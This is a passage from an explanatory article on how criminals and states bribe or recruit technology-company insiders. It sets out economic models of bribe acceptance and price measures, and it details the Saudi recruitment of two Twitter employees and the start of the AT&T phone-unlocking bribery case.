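# Bribery and foreign-state recruitment of technology company employees for privileged access

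## What it means to buy an insider, and how to measure the price

Buying an insider means paying or otherwise persuading someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems to use that access on an outsider's behalf. Both criminals and governments do this. Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. Outsiders paid AT&T call-centre staff to unlock phones, and criminals bribed support workers in India who could open the customer records of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.

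Economists have modelled bribes to police officers and other officials since at least the 1970s, and with some adjustment their models can help estimate the cost of buying an insider's help at a technology company. That cost matters to any company whose staff can reach valuable data, and recently to AI companies, where a small number of people may be able to copy or alter a very expensive system.

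### Insiders and the routes to them

CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, defines insiders broadly in *Defining Insider Threats* as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include employees, custodians and repair staff. A narrower definition is more suitable for studying prices, in which an insider is a person whose job, as an employee or contractor, gives them legitimate access to an organisation's systems. This excludes former staff and people who merely know a company well, but includes outsourced customer-service agents who work for a supplier and can open the client company's customer records. CISA classes contractors and vendors as "third-party threats", and insiders who work with an outside party as "collusive threats".

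Privileged access is the power to see or change things in a system that ordinary users cannot. Security standards sometimes define it more narrowly. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *privileged user* as someone an organisation trusts with "security-relevant functions", which suggests a system administrator. Its entry for *privileged access account holder* is broader and gives special access to software applications as an example. The wider definition is more useful here because a support agent with no administrative rights can look up a customer's address and balance, which may be all a thief needs. Under least privilege, an organisation gives each person only the access their present duties require, which limits what any one of them can sell.

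Some insiders, such as keyholders, have far more access than others. A keyholder is a person whose approval, password or cryptographic key is needed for a protected action, such as copying, changing or shutting down an AI system. An organisation can also require any k of its n keyholders to agree before the action happens, a rule called k-of-n control.

The buyer is the outsider, criminal or state, who pays or recruits the insider. Buyers have four routes:

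- **Bribery.** The buyer offers money or goods in return for an act.
- **Recruitment through loyalty or career.** The buyer appeals to nationality, politics, faith or family, or holds out a better position. Money may follow, but it is not the main inducement.
- **Coercion.** The buyer threatens the insider or someone close to them, or blackmails them.
- **Planting.** The buyer gets their own person hired, so that the allegiance comes before the access.

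Remote work is relevant to the last of these because an employer may never meet the person it hires. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's revised insider-threat guide, published in September 2026, has new material on how remote and hybrid work change an organisation's control over physical and digital access.

In practice, buyers combine bribery with favours, personal appeals and blackmail. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief in the 1990s, bought judges, politicians and broadcasters, and he kept receipts, signed contracts and videotapes of the deals. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used those records to work out how much he paid each kind of person. Montesinos also offered promotions and help with lawsuits, and talked constantly of friendship and teamwork. He blackmailed people with film from cameras that his agents had hidden in a brothel. The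 tapes of officials taking his bribes gave him similar leverage over anyone who might turn on him.

### The acceptance condition

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, modelled the choice facing a police officer or auditor to whom someone offers a bribe. In simplified form, the acceptance condition is that a bribe succeeds if

b ≥ pL + m

where b is the bribe, p the chance of detection, L the loss that follows detection (the job, future pay, perhaps prison) and m the insider's moral reluctance, expressed in money. The reasoning takes one step. An insider who refuses stays where they are. An insider who accepts gains b, expects to lose L with probability p, and has to live with m. Accepting is worthwhile when b − pL − m is not negative.

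Two examples with invented numbers show the scale. A support worker with no scruples (m = 0) has $7,000 to lose and a 20 per cent chance of detection (p = 0.2), so the threshold is 0.2 × $7,000, or $1,400. An engineer with the same p and m has $1.5 million to lose in pay, shares and liberty, so the threshold is $300,000. If each has scruples worth $5,000, the support worker's threshold more than quadruples to $6,400, while the engineer's rises only to $305,000. With these numbers, conscience accounts for most of the support worker's threshold, while the engineer's still comes almost entirely from fear of loss.

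The other recruitment routes change this calculation. Loyalty to the buyer's cause lowers m and can push it below zero, in which case the insider may help for nothing. If the buyer threatens the insider with a harm that the insider values at t, the threshold falls to pL + m − t. The condition barely applies to a planted worker, who took the job in order to betray the employer.

Becker and Stigler's condition is stricter than the simplified one because the insider forfeits the bribe if caught. Olken sets it out for MIT students in *Corruption Lecture*. An honest enforcer earns a wage w. A corrupt one is caught with probability p and gets only an outside wage v, but otherwise earns w plus the bribe b. The expected earnings are equal when b = (w − v) × p/(1 − p). If we use w − v for L, the multiplier at p = 0.2 is 0.25, and the invented thresholds become $1,750 and $375,000. Olken and Pande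 (2012), in *Corruption in Developing Countries*, add a "dishonesty cost" that corresponds to m, except that only an official who escapes detection bears it.

The gap between the two versions widens as detection becomes more likely. At p = 0.5, the support worker's threshold is $3,500 in the simplified version and $7,000 in the stricter one. As p approaches 1, the stricter threshold grows without limit, while the simplified one approaches L + m. Which version fits a case depends on whether the insider can spend or hide the money before anyone tries to seize it. Detection is close to certain on some blockchains, where validators (the operators who confirm transactions) put up a stake that the protocol can confiscate. *Economic Security of Multiple Shared Security Protocols* (2025) subtracts the whole confiscated amount from the bribe in its bribery condition, with no discount for the chance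 of escape.

Outside blockchains, p is hard to estimate. In Olken's experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, the chance of a government audit rose from 4 per cent to 100 per cent in randomly chosen villages. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points, but some 19 per cent of the money was still missing. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but most were paperwork failures, too weak to support a prosecution. So p is the chance of punishment, which can be far lower than the chance of inspection. Logging every customer record that a company's agents open raises p only if somebody reads the logs and can tell a bribed lookup from an ordinary one.

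Better pay ought to raise the price of an insider, since it raises L, but the evidence is mixed, for reasons the model partly explains. Olken and Pande describe a crackdown on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in the 1990s. The prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by about 15 per cent during the first nine months, when auditing was most intense, and later settled at about 10 per cent below their old level. Purchasing officers' salaries made a measurable difference only in the later period, when auditing was laxer. According to *Money and Politics*, a set of Syracuse University course slides, salary works as a defence when monitoring is partial. Without monitoring nobody loses the wage, so its size is irrelevant, and under perfect monitoring nobody keeps the bribe.

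The price of a bribe also depends on how many colleagues are honest. In one of Olken's classroom models, the chance of detection, p, equals the honest share of the workforce. If a fifth of a team takes bribes, p is 0.8, and the stricter formula gives a price of $28,000 for the hypothetical support worker. If four-fifths do, p is 0.2 and the price drops to $1,750. The linear relation is too simple to take literally, but it is plausible that detection becomes less likely in a large support centre as more workers take bribes, so the first recruit may well be the most expensive.

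None of these formulas has a term for what the access is worth to the buyer. Suppose the support worker's login opens records worth $50,000 to a thief, or $50 million. The threshold is $1,400 either way. The value of the access only caps what a buyer will offer, and bargaining settles the price somewhere between the insider's floor and the buyer's ceiling. (Least privilege works on the ceiling: it leaves less to buy, and does nothing to make the person more reluctant.)

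Peru offers rare evidence on where in that range prices settle. Montesinos needed ten more votes for a majority in Congress and had 69 opposition members to choose from. Most of the politicians in his records got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. The largest television channel got $1.5 million a month, because a single popular channel outside his control could expose him. McMillan and Zoido attribute the gap largely to bargaining power, since people Montesinos could replace got little more than their floor, while those he couldn't replace took a share of the surplus. The comparison is imperfect because channel owners were richer than judges and politicians, so their floors were probably higher, and McMillan and Zoido also argue that Montesinos thought more was at stake with television. But theory also supports the bargaining explanation. Olken and Pande note that when either of two officials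 can issue a permit, competition between them pushes the bribe down. Several hundred support agents who can all open the same customer records are in a similar position.

Approaching more people increases the buyer's risk, however, because each person offered a bribe might tell their employer or the police. The chance that a person does so is the report probability. It is not part of the acceptance condition, which covers only the insider's own gains and losses.

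### Four measures of the price

The price of an insider is everything of value they received or were promised, including gifts, jobs and favours. Four figures help to compare cases, but each leaves something out.

The simplest measure of price is the total paid. It doesn't show how many people shared the money or over what period, and in practice it tends to include only cash, which is easiest to count. One judge on Peru's elections board negotiated jobs for his wife and son and payment for his daughter's education in the United States, none of which has an obvious dollar value. Reported sums can also be wrong. When researchers rode with truck drivers in the Indonesian province of Aceh and recorded every bribe, the amounts came to about half of what drivers on comparable trips reported in a survey. Olken and Pande suspect that the drivers exaggerated because their firms reimbursed them for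 average bribes. A criminal defendant, by contrast, has an incentive to understate the amount.

Months of salary is the total paid divided by the insider's monthly pay, which allows comparison between a call centre in a poor country and an engineering office in a rich one. Peru's senior judges mostly received two or three times their official salaries each month. But salary is only one part of L. If the invented support worker earns $350 a month, the $1,400 bribe is four months' pay; if the engineer earns $25,000 a month, the $300,000 bribe is twelve. The engineer looks three times as hard to corrupt, although both are equally likely to be caught and neither has any scruples, because the engineer's potential loss is a larger multiple of salary. The measure leaves out debts, savings and the likely prison term.

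Payment per record or act is a useful measure when a scheme pays by the item. Montesinos paid the tabloid *El Tío* this way: a short article cost him $500, a full-page article $5,000, and a front-page headline between $3,000 and $4,000. For bulk theft, the measure can mislead. If the support worker copies 70,000 customer records for $1,400, the rate is only two cents a record because copying is easy, but the worker weighed the full $1,400 against the whole risk.

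The damage ratio is the victim's estimated loss divided by the total paid to insiders. A loss of $14 million on bribes of $1,400 would give a ratio of 10,000. The ratio measures harm to the victim, though readers can easily mistake it for the buyer's profit. Much of a company's loss may be spending on refunds, lawyers and repairs, none of which goes to the buyer. The ratio also leaves out the buyer's spending on middlemen and failed approaches, which may be heavy. The loss estimate itself tends to come from the victim, who may have reasons to overstate or understate it.

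All four measures depend on knowing about the case, and most of what the public knows comes from court records. Those records cover people who accepted an offer and were caught. They leave out people who refused, so the recorded prices are a poor guide to what it would take to buy a typical employee, and are probably too low. They also leave out insiders who accepted and were never caught, who may have been more careful, better paid, or both. The Peruvian archive avoids part of this problem because it came from the buyer's own files, but it too consists almost entirely of people who accepted. A rare exception is Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of a television channel, who later told a reporter that he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. About six months after the offer, the government stripped him of his citizenship, and a compliant judge assigned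 his channel to other shareholders.

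## Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees, 2014 to 2015

Two employees at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters accessed the private account details of Saudi government critics between December 2014 and November 2015. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and $300,000 from an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him and has never stood trial.

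The evidence about Abouammo is stronger than the evidence about Alzabarah. The fullest accounts of Abouammo's conduct are a trial judge's order of December 2022 and a December 2024 opinion by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Both are reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), and both draw on testimony that defence lawyers could challenge. Most of the detail about Alzabarah comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020), which sets out what prosecutors intended to prove.

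### From an office tour to a watch

Abouammo joined Twitter in November 2013 as media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. His job was to bring influential people onto the platform and support them, which included passing on their requests for verified badges and their complaints about impostors. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, and the company saw the country as a key prospect for growth. His work therefore included contact with people close to the Saudi rulers.

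In May 2014, according to the indictment, a US-Saudi trade organisation in Washington asked Abouammo to arrange an office tour for a group of Saudi "entrepreneurs". The group that came on 13 June included Bader Binasaker (also written al-Asaker), who ran Prince Mohammed's personal foundation, MiSK, managed the prince's private finances and travelled with him. Binasaker emailed Abouammo that day, asking that Twitter verify the prince's account. By the next day he had Abouammo's phone number and personal Skype account.

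These early requests were ordinary business. Abouammo couldn't approve verifications and could only forward requests to the team that did. The first sign of anything beyond that came in November, when Ahmed Almutairi, who controlled a Saudi social media company that worked for the royal family, emailed him to ask for an urgent meeting about their "mutual interest". They met near Twitter's offices on 20 November. According to the trial judge, Edward Chen, Abouammo contacted Binasaker six days later and asked to meet in London.

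They met there on 5 December, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch. They also talked about @mujtahidd, a widely followed anonymous account that accused the Saudi royal family of corruption and incompetence. Twitter's policy required staff to tell their manager and the head of human resources about any gift worth more than $100, and then send it back. Abouammo kept the watch and did not report it.

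At the trial, his lawyers argued that lavish gifts were a normal part of Saudi business culture and that other Twitter staff had also broken the $100 rule. A colleague who dealt with Russian partners had accepted signed sports memorabilia, concert tickets and gaming equipment, and a Twitter vice-president had accepted a day of camel rides and a long meal on a visit to Saudi Arabia. Ana Carmen Neboisa, who worked with MiSK through a US-Saudi business council, had received $20,000 when she became an American citizen. Judge Chen found the comparisons weak because the colleagues' gifts were worth far less and nobody suggested that the colleague who dealt with Russian partners had given away confidential information.

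The defence evidence helps explain how the recruitment could go unnoticed. If partnership staff regularly accepted presents from the people they looked after, neither a present nor a friendly relationship with a prince's aide would have been much of a warning sign. Abouammo told colleagues about his strong relationship with the royal team. He also understood the custom, later telling the FBI that Saudis were extravagant givers but expected something in return.

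### The lookups

Twitter gave its partnership managers a tool called Profile Viewer to assess requests for verification and complaints about abusive or fake accounts. An employee who entered a username could see the account's recent activity, email address, phone number and IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, testified that an email address or phone number can be enough to identify a person. Being identified could be very dangerous for an anonymous critic of the Saudi royal family.

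Abouammo opened @mujtahidd in Profile Viewer on 12 December 2014, a week after the London meeting. According to the indictment, he did so on six more days: 5 and 27 January and 4, 7, 18 and 24 February 2015. Twitter's logs, which prosecutors produced at trial, support that count. On 17 January, Binasaker emailed Abouammo a dossier that accused the account of slandering the royal family in breach of Saudi law, with a note referring to their discussion in London. In February, Binasaker complained about another account, @HSANATT, which Twitter suspended for impersonating a Saudi government official. Abouammo looked up that user's email address as well.

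Prosecutors claimed in the indictment that Abouammo's duties never required him to see a user's private information. But Twitter had given him the Profile Viewer tool, and he was responsible for handling complaints about impostors. His lawyers pointed out that the tool displays confidential details whenever someone opens a profile, so the logs were not proof that he had looked at them. They also used the logs to show that other employees had opened @mujtahidd. Abouammo's lookups were suspicious because of the emails and payments around them.

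No record has emerged of Abouammo passing account information to Binasaker. The two men spoke by phone and on WhatsApp, which is encrypted, and investigators never recovered their messages. Judge Chen acknowledged "no direct evidence" that Abouammo had passed on the information, but found a significant amount of circumstantial evidence. Binasaker had asked about both accounts, and Abouammo had then accessed them. The men were in frequent contact, and Abouammo admitted to the FBI that Binasaker had pressed him to access @mujtahidd. Abouammo denied passing on any private data.

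Official descriptions differ on whether Abouammo provided users' private information. In announcing the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice said the trial evidence had shown that he took bribes to convey it. The Ninth Circuit wrote that he "allegedly" provided it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan stated as fact that he had given a Saudi official confidential information about two dissidents in return for $300,000, but the ruling concerned a different question, so the Court did not need to examine the evidence for that statement. The inference that he provided the information is still strong, because it is hard to find an innocent reason for a prince's aide to send $100,000 to a Twitter employee through a relative's account in Lebanon.

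### What Binasaker paid

Only part of what Abouammo received reached him while he still had access to Twitter's systems.

| Date | What Abouammo received | His position |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2014 | Hublot watch | Twitter employee |
| 13 February 2015 | $100,000, to a Lebanese account in his father's name | Twitter employee |
| 5 July 2015 | $100,000, to the same account | Left six weeks earlier |
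| January 2016 | $100,000, to his consultancy's US account | Left eight months earlier |

Abouammo left Twitter on 22 May 2015. A U.S. Department of Justice press release on the verdict wrongly gives the date as May 2021. Because the release places the second transfer shortly after his departure, anyone relying on it would misdate the transfer too.

The February payment arrived between two of the @mujtahidd lookups. Abouammo had recently opened the Lebanese account, and he brought some of the money to the United States in instalments of about $10,000 labelled "family fund". The judge thought a jury could reasonably see the small sums, the label and the use of his father's name as attempts to hide where the money came from. On 8 March Abouammo messaged Binasaker, promising that "we will delete evil my brother", and Binasaker replied with a thumbs-up.

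When the July transfer went through, Binasaker apologised for the delay. Abouammo, who no longer worked at Twitter, replied a few days later by asking whether Binasaker needed anything from the company. The apology suggests that both men regarded the money as already owed, which would make it payment for something Abouammo had done or agreed to do. The money could also have been a retainer for future help. After leaving Twitter, Abouammo set up a social media consultancy and passed Saudi requests to his former colleagues, who asked him to have Saudi officials contact the company directly. According to the indictment, he kept forwarding requests until at least March 2016.

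He told the FBI that the money was for this consultancy, and he did do some work of that kind. But he also told agents that Binasaker had paid him nothing until after he left Twitter. That was false, because the February transfer came more than three months before he left.

In the indictment, prosecutors said the watch was worth "at least $20,000". Abouammo offered it for sale online at $42,000, but in 2018 he told the FBI that it was plasticky, cheap and worth about $500. The $500 figure can be disregarded because he was under investigation and had tried to sell the watch for 84 times as much. Sellers rarely get more than they ask for, so the true value was probably between $20,000 and $42,000.

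The total depends on which of these values one uses and how many transfers count as bribes. Prosecutors alleged gains of about $320,000, which matches all three transfers plus the watch at its minimum value. After the conviction, the trial court ordered Abouammo to forfeit $242,000, exactly the sum of the two Lebanese transfers and the watch at its asking price. If the court calculated the figure this way, it left out the January 2016 payment, perhaps because that money went to a business account long after the lookups had ended. Abouammo would then have been allowed to keep $100,000 of what Binasaker gave him, whereas the stricter version of the acceptance condition assumes full forfeiture.

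If everything he received counts as payment for the account information, the price was between $320,000 and $342,000, or at least $160,000 for each of the two accounts the courts connected to him. If only the watch and the February transfer count, which he received while he could still open profiles, the price was between $120,000 and $142,000, or at least $60,000 an account. The higher total probably includes some payment for his consultancy work, and the lower one probably leaves out money Binasaker already owed him. Either way, Saudi Arabia paid a great deal for a few contact details. It wanted information about one particular critic, so another user's details would not have met its need.

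Abouammo was under pressure from his Saudi contacts as well as influenced by money. He told the FBI that he left Twitter partly because of "mounting pressure" from his contacts in the Saudi government, and that Binasaker was unhappy about his decision. His account was self-serving but plausible. Binasaker had requests that only someone inside Twitter could meet, and once Abouammo had accepted the watch and hidden it from his employer, refusing the next request would have become more awkward.

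### Foreign agent and dishonest employee

Prosecutors charged Abouammo under two main bodies of law, one covering his duty to the United States and the other his duty to Twitter.

Section 951 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to act in the country as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. The law defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official. The maximum sentence is ten years. The law grew out of the Espionage Act of 1917, but prosecutors need not prove that the agent stole a state secret or even was paid. The question in Abouammo's case was whether he had agreed to access, monitor and convey information for Binasaker, and the jury could infer such an agreement without seeing a message in which he sent the data.

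Abouammo argued on appeal that Binasaker was not a foreign official. Binasaker ran a foundation that UNESCO recognised as a non-governmental organisation. Kristin Diwan, the prosecution's expert on Saudi politics, testified that power in the kingdom comes from closeness to the rulers and that foundations like MiSK advance the agenda of the royals who set them up. Binasaker's own visa application for a trip to Camp David in May 2015 was more damaging. He had applied for a visa reserved for diplomatic and official travellers, giving his occupation as "government" and his employer as "Royal Court".

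The Ninth Circuit found it unnecessary to decide exactly what counts as an official. The evidence showed that Abouammo knowingly acted for the Saudi government, whatever Binasaker's title, and the visa application would have satisfied even the narrow definition the defence wanted. After the ruling, insiders whom a state approaches through a charity or a prince's private staff cannot defend themselves simply by arguing that their contact held no government post.

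Under the theory of honest services fraud, an employee who takes a bribe deprives the employer of the honest work it is owed. Prosecutors can charge the scheme under the federal wire fraud law if it uses electronic communications. They must prove an exchange of one thing for another, but the parties don't have to put the bargain into words. A jury can infer it from a pattern of gifts in one direction and favours in the other. Judge Chen held that the jury had ample evidence of such a pattern.

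Prosecutors also accused Abouammo of ordinary wire fraud, which means using deception to take money or property. His lawyers argued that users' email addresses and phone numbers do not belong to Twitter. The judge disagreed, citing a California law that gives employers almost everything an employee acquires through the job, apart from pay. He compared user data to a customer list. He did not have to answer the separate question of whether users own their details.

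On 9 August 2022 the jury found Abouammo guilty on six counts: acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, one count of wire and honest services fraud, two of money laundering, and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts.

Abouammo's single fraud conviction rested on the exchange of messages in July 2015, after he had left Twitter, but his money-laundering convictions concerned transfers he had made in March and June. His lawyers argued that he could not have laundered the proceeds of a fraud that had not yet happened. Judge Chen answered that inconsistent verdicts can stand, and that the jury may have read the July messages as confirming what the earlier money had been for.

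Abouammo's lawyers also noted that the jury had acquitted him on every fraud count based on the conduct of Alzabarah or Almutairi. Yet it convicted him of conspiracy, which prosecutors had presented as a plan among the three men. The judge upheld the conviction but called the matter "somewhat of a close call". Abouammo knew that Alzabarah wanted a job in Saudi Arabia and might have introduced him to Binasaker for that reason alone. Abouammo did not contest the conspiracy conviction on appeal, but the evidence that he helped recruit a second insider is weaker than the evidence that he took bribes himself.

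### Ali Alzabarah

Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had worked at Twitter since August 2013, was a site reliability engineer. He maintained the hardware and software that kept Twitter running. A Twitter witness testified at Abouammo's trial that Alzabarah could access more user data than Abouammo could. According to the indictment, his job did not require him to see any user's private information. If that is right, under least privilege he would have had no private user data to sell, and Binasaker would have had little reason to recruit him.

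Alzabarah sent his CV to Almutairi and met him in February 2015. On 14 May, while Prince Mohammed and Binasaker were in the Washington area with an official delegation, Alzabarah flew across the country for a meeting and returned the same day. Prosecutors placed the meeting at the home of a Saudi embassy employee in Virginia. He first accessed the @mujtahidd account on 21 May, the day before Abouammo, the Saudis' first insider, left Twitter.

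The rest of this account relies largely on allegations in the indictment that no jury has considered. Prosecutors alleged that between May and November 2015 Alzabarah opened the private details of dozens of users, including critics of the Saudi government, and passed what he found to Binasaker and others. On 29 May he spoke to Binasaker by phone three times and looked up two accounts within about an hour. The Saudi government sent Twitter emergency disclosure requests for the same two accounts that day. US law allows a company to hand over user data voluntarily in response to such a request if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The timing suggests that the lookups and the requests were coordinated. Saudi officials may have wanted an official source for details they already had from Alzabarah, though the indictment does not allege this.

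In July he took personal leave and travelled to Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors alleged that while there he used his Twitter laptop and login to open the details of hundreds of users, and that on 29 July he connected the laptop to the wireless network at Almutairi's company. He looked up @mujtahidd on nine days between May and September, including repeatedly on 28 September, the day the account's owner reported that someone had hacked or compromised it.

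Estimates of how many people he exposed differ considerably. The Register's *Ex-Twitter staff charged with spying for Saudi royals* (2019) reported, from the original criminal complaint, that he leaked as many as 6,000 profile records. In a U.S. Department of Justice release from the same week, a federal prosecutor spoke of known critics and "thousands" of other users. The indictment filed eight months later mentions only "dozens" and "hundreds". The lower figures may cover only particular periods, so they don't disprove the complaint's figure, but no court has tested that allegation.

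Alzabarah's reward is even less certain. Prosecutors alleged in general terms that Binasaker rewarded both men with gifts, cash and promises of future benefits, but they gave no sum for Alzabarah. The only specific reward is a job in Saudi Arabia with MiSK, the prince's own foundation, where he was working by January 2016 and still worked when Judge Chen described the case in 2022. Any calculation of cost per record that counts only cash would make his information appear free. The job may have been worth more to him than Abouammo's $300,000, particularly as he had wanted to work in Saudi Arabia before the scheme began.

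Alzabarah's escape also shows that a state can protect a recruit who is caught better than a criminal gang can. Twitter managers questioned him on 2 December 2015 and put him on administrative leave. He told them he had opened the accounts out of curiosity. According to the indictment, he contacted Binasaker the same day, and Binasaker contacted an employee of the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles to arrange Alzabarah's departure. On 3 December Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia and resigned by email. An American employee caught selling data to a gang can expect to lose a career and perhaps spend several years in prison. Alzabarah lost his job at Twitter, but his new employer gave him another in Saudi Arabia, where American prosecutors couldn't reach him. A buyer who can promise this kind of protection lowers the recruit's risk, and so can recruit some people for less money.

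### How the scheme came to light

Twitter had a record of the lookups from the start, because a system called Guano logged each time an employee used Profile Viewer. Seth Wilson, who led the company's threat management team, explained at the trial how he had used those logs to reconstruct what Abouammo and Alzabarah had opened. But Alzabarah's lookups continued for about six months before Twitter confronted him. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary of a 2018 *New York Times* article, the company acted because it was warned in late 2015 that Saudi operatives had groomed him. The logs became useful once Twitter knew whose activity to examine.

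Abouammo might have escaped notice if he had not introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker. Abouammo had left Twitter more than six months before the confrontation. FBI agents first approached him on 20 October 2018, when they learned that the *Times* was about to reveal their investigation and flew from California to his home in Seattle. He asked at once whether they had come about the article. He told them he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials.

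The interview lasted several hours. Abouammo claimed that $100,000 of the money was a consulting fee. When the agents asked for paperwork, he went upstairs to get an invoice from his computer. He first emailed them an unrelated invoice. About half an hour after going upstairs, he sent a second one, for a year of social media consulting for MiSK. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while the agents were waiting downstairs.

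FBI agents arrested Abouammo in Seattle on 5 November 2019, almost five years after he first accessed the @mujtahidd account. Courthouse News reported that there were federal warrants for Alzabarah and Almutairi, whom the authorities believed to be in Saudi Arabia. A company's logs can therefore make eventual detection likely but do little to deter an employee who expects to have left the company or the country before anyone reads them.

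### What happened to the users

The worst harm described in court was to a man who had worked for the Red Cross in Saudi Arabia and used a Twitter account to post satire about the government. His sister testified at Abouammo's sentencing that Saudi authorities detained him because of the account, held him in solitary confinement, and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and has since disappeared.

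The Ninth Circuit recounted this testimony but did not connect the man's arrest to any lookup by Abouammo. The accounts it connected to Abouammo were @mujtahidd and @HSANATT. If a Twitter insider exposed the aid worker, it was more likely Alzabarah, who allegedly opened hundreds or thousands of profiles, but this is only a guess. The Saudi authorities could also have identified the man in some other way. His treatment shows what could happen to a critic whose name they learned, but it is much weaker evidence that either employee supplied the name.

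The Register included Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents killed in 2018, among the critics whose accounts were linked to the leaked records. The indictment does not confirm this, because prosecutors identified users only by number.

The harm in this case is hard to express as a damage ratio, because even a careful estimate of Twitter's losses would leave out most of it. Twitter was the legal victim, having lost control of some data and the honest service of two employees, but its users were the people at risk of prison or torture.

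### The sentence and the appeals

The federal sentencing guidelines recommended 70 to 87 months in prison for Abouammo's fraud, laundering and record-falsifying offences. Judge Chen sentenced him to 42 months, followed by three years of supervised release, and ordered the forfeiture. He imposed another 42 months, to run at the same time, for the foreign-agent conviction, which had no guideline of its own.

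In December 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld all the convictions Abouammo challenged but vacated his sentence and ordered resentencing. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a resentencing. The Star-Telegram reported that he left prison in June 2025 while his appeal was still unfinished.

The rest of the appeal concerned the fake invoice. Abouammo had created it in Seattle, but prosecutors tried him in San Francisco, where the investigating agents were based. The lower courts had allowed this because he intended the invoice to obstruct an investigation there. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. The law prohibits falsifying a document with intent to obstruct an investigation, and the crime is complete once the document exists, even if its author never uses it. Because the whole offence took place in Seattle, Abouammo should have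 been tried on that charge there. The Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

The decision left in place the convictions for acting as a foreign agent, conspiracy, fraud and money laundering. The justices did not suggest that the invoice was genuine.

### Peiter Zatko's complaint

On 23 August 2022, two weeks after the verdict, the *Washington Post* reported that Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, had accused the company of far wider failings. Zatko had held the post from November 2020 until January 2022, when the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, dismissed him. He sent his complaint to the Justice Department and two regulators in July 2022. He claimed that Twitter had tolerated or been complicit in foreign governments' attempts to exploit its platform and staff, and that there were foreign "agents on Twitter payroll".

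Zatko also alleged that about half of Twitter's 10,000 employees could access sensitive live systems and user data, that insider threats went "virtually unmonitored", and that the company kept no log of what engineers did in the live environment. He said he was fired for raising such problems with executives and the board. If he was right, an employee five years later could have done what Alzabarah did with less chance of being traced.

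Abouammo's lawyers requested a new trial because of Zatko's complaint. They argued that Twitter could hardly call the data its confidential property if it protected the data so poorly, and that jurors might have doubted the access logs had they known of Zatko's claims. Judge Chen accepted that the complaint suggested weak security, in contrast to the testimony of Twitter's witnesses, but he denied the request. He reasoned that stealing confidential data is fraud whether the theft is easy or hard. He also noted that Zatko had not mentioned Guano, the system that logged the use of Profile Viewer, and had joined Twitter more than five years after Abouammo left.

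Twitter's public position when the Saudi charges became known in 2019 had been quite different from Zatko's. The company thanked the FBI and the Justice Department for their investigation and stressed its commitment to protecting users' privacy, Courthouse News reported. At the trial, Roth described the policies that every employee had to accept, and told a prosecutor that being able to open a user's data did not mean an employee was allowed to.

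## AT&T call-centre staff paid to unlock phones, and phone company staff paid per SIM swap

Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada who lived in Karachi, bribed call-centre workers at the American phone company AT&T between 2012 and 2017. He and his partners used the workers' access to unlock about 1.9 million phones, paying an average of roughly 50 cents in bribes per phone. Saudi Arabia had paid at least $60,000 for each of the two Twitter accounts connected to Abouammo, but it needed information about particular people. Fahd could make money from almost any locked phone, so he wanted to unlock as many as possible.

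### Why a locked phone was worth money

New iPhones and similar models cost hundreds of dollars at the time, and many of the best cost more than $500. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018), AT&T made them affordable by subsidising the price or offering interest-free instalments to customers who signed long service contracts. Software locked the phones to AT&T's network, and the company removed the lock only when a customer had met certain conditions, such as paying off the phone.

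A customer whose phone was unlocked early could switch to a cheaper carrier and stop paying AT&T. The phone was also worth more second-hand, because it would work on any compatible network worldwide. AT&T then lost the remaining instalments, service fees, or both.

Several websites sold early unlocks openly. GeekWire reported that Swift Unlocks of Anaheim, California, charged between $10 and $50. It advertised to travellers who wanted to use a foreign SIM card and to people hoping for a better resale price, and it assured customers that the service was legal. It also accepted phones that their owners had reported lost or stolen, but warned that these would only work outside the United States. Fahd was selling a product that ordinary people already bought online, whereas stolen customer records are worth nothing until the thief or someone else uses them to commit a second crime.

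Fahd was partly a wholesaler. According to the indictment, he and his partner, Ghulam Jiwani, received lists of phones from businesses that sold unlocking to the public. Jiwani negotiated prices with these businesses, collected their payments and told them which phones the AT&T workers had unlocked. Fahd's relationship with Swift Unlocks is unclear. The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* (2021) treats the website as his own, while AT&T said in a 2015 lawsuit that a California businessman ran it.

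He needed customer-service staff at an AT&T call centre in Bothell, near Seattle, who could submit unlock requests for eligible customers through the company's internal software. Many people in the building presumably had this modest level of privileged access. It was valuable because the software also let workers unlock ineligible phones, so AT&T was relying on their honesty.

### Recruits who found other recruits

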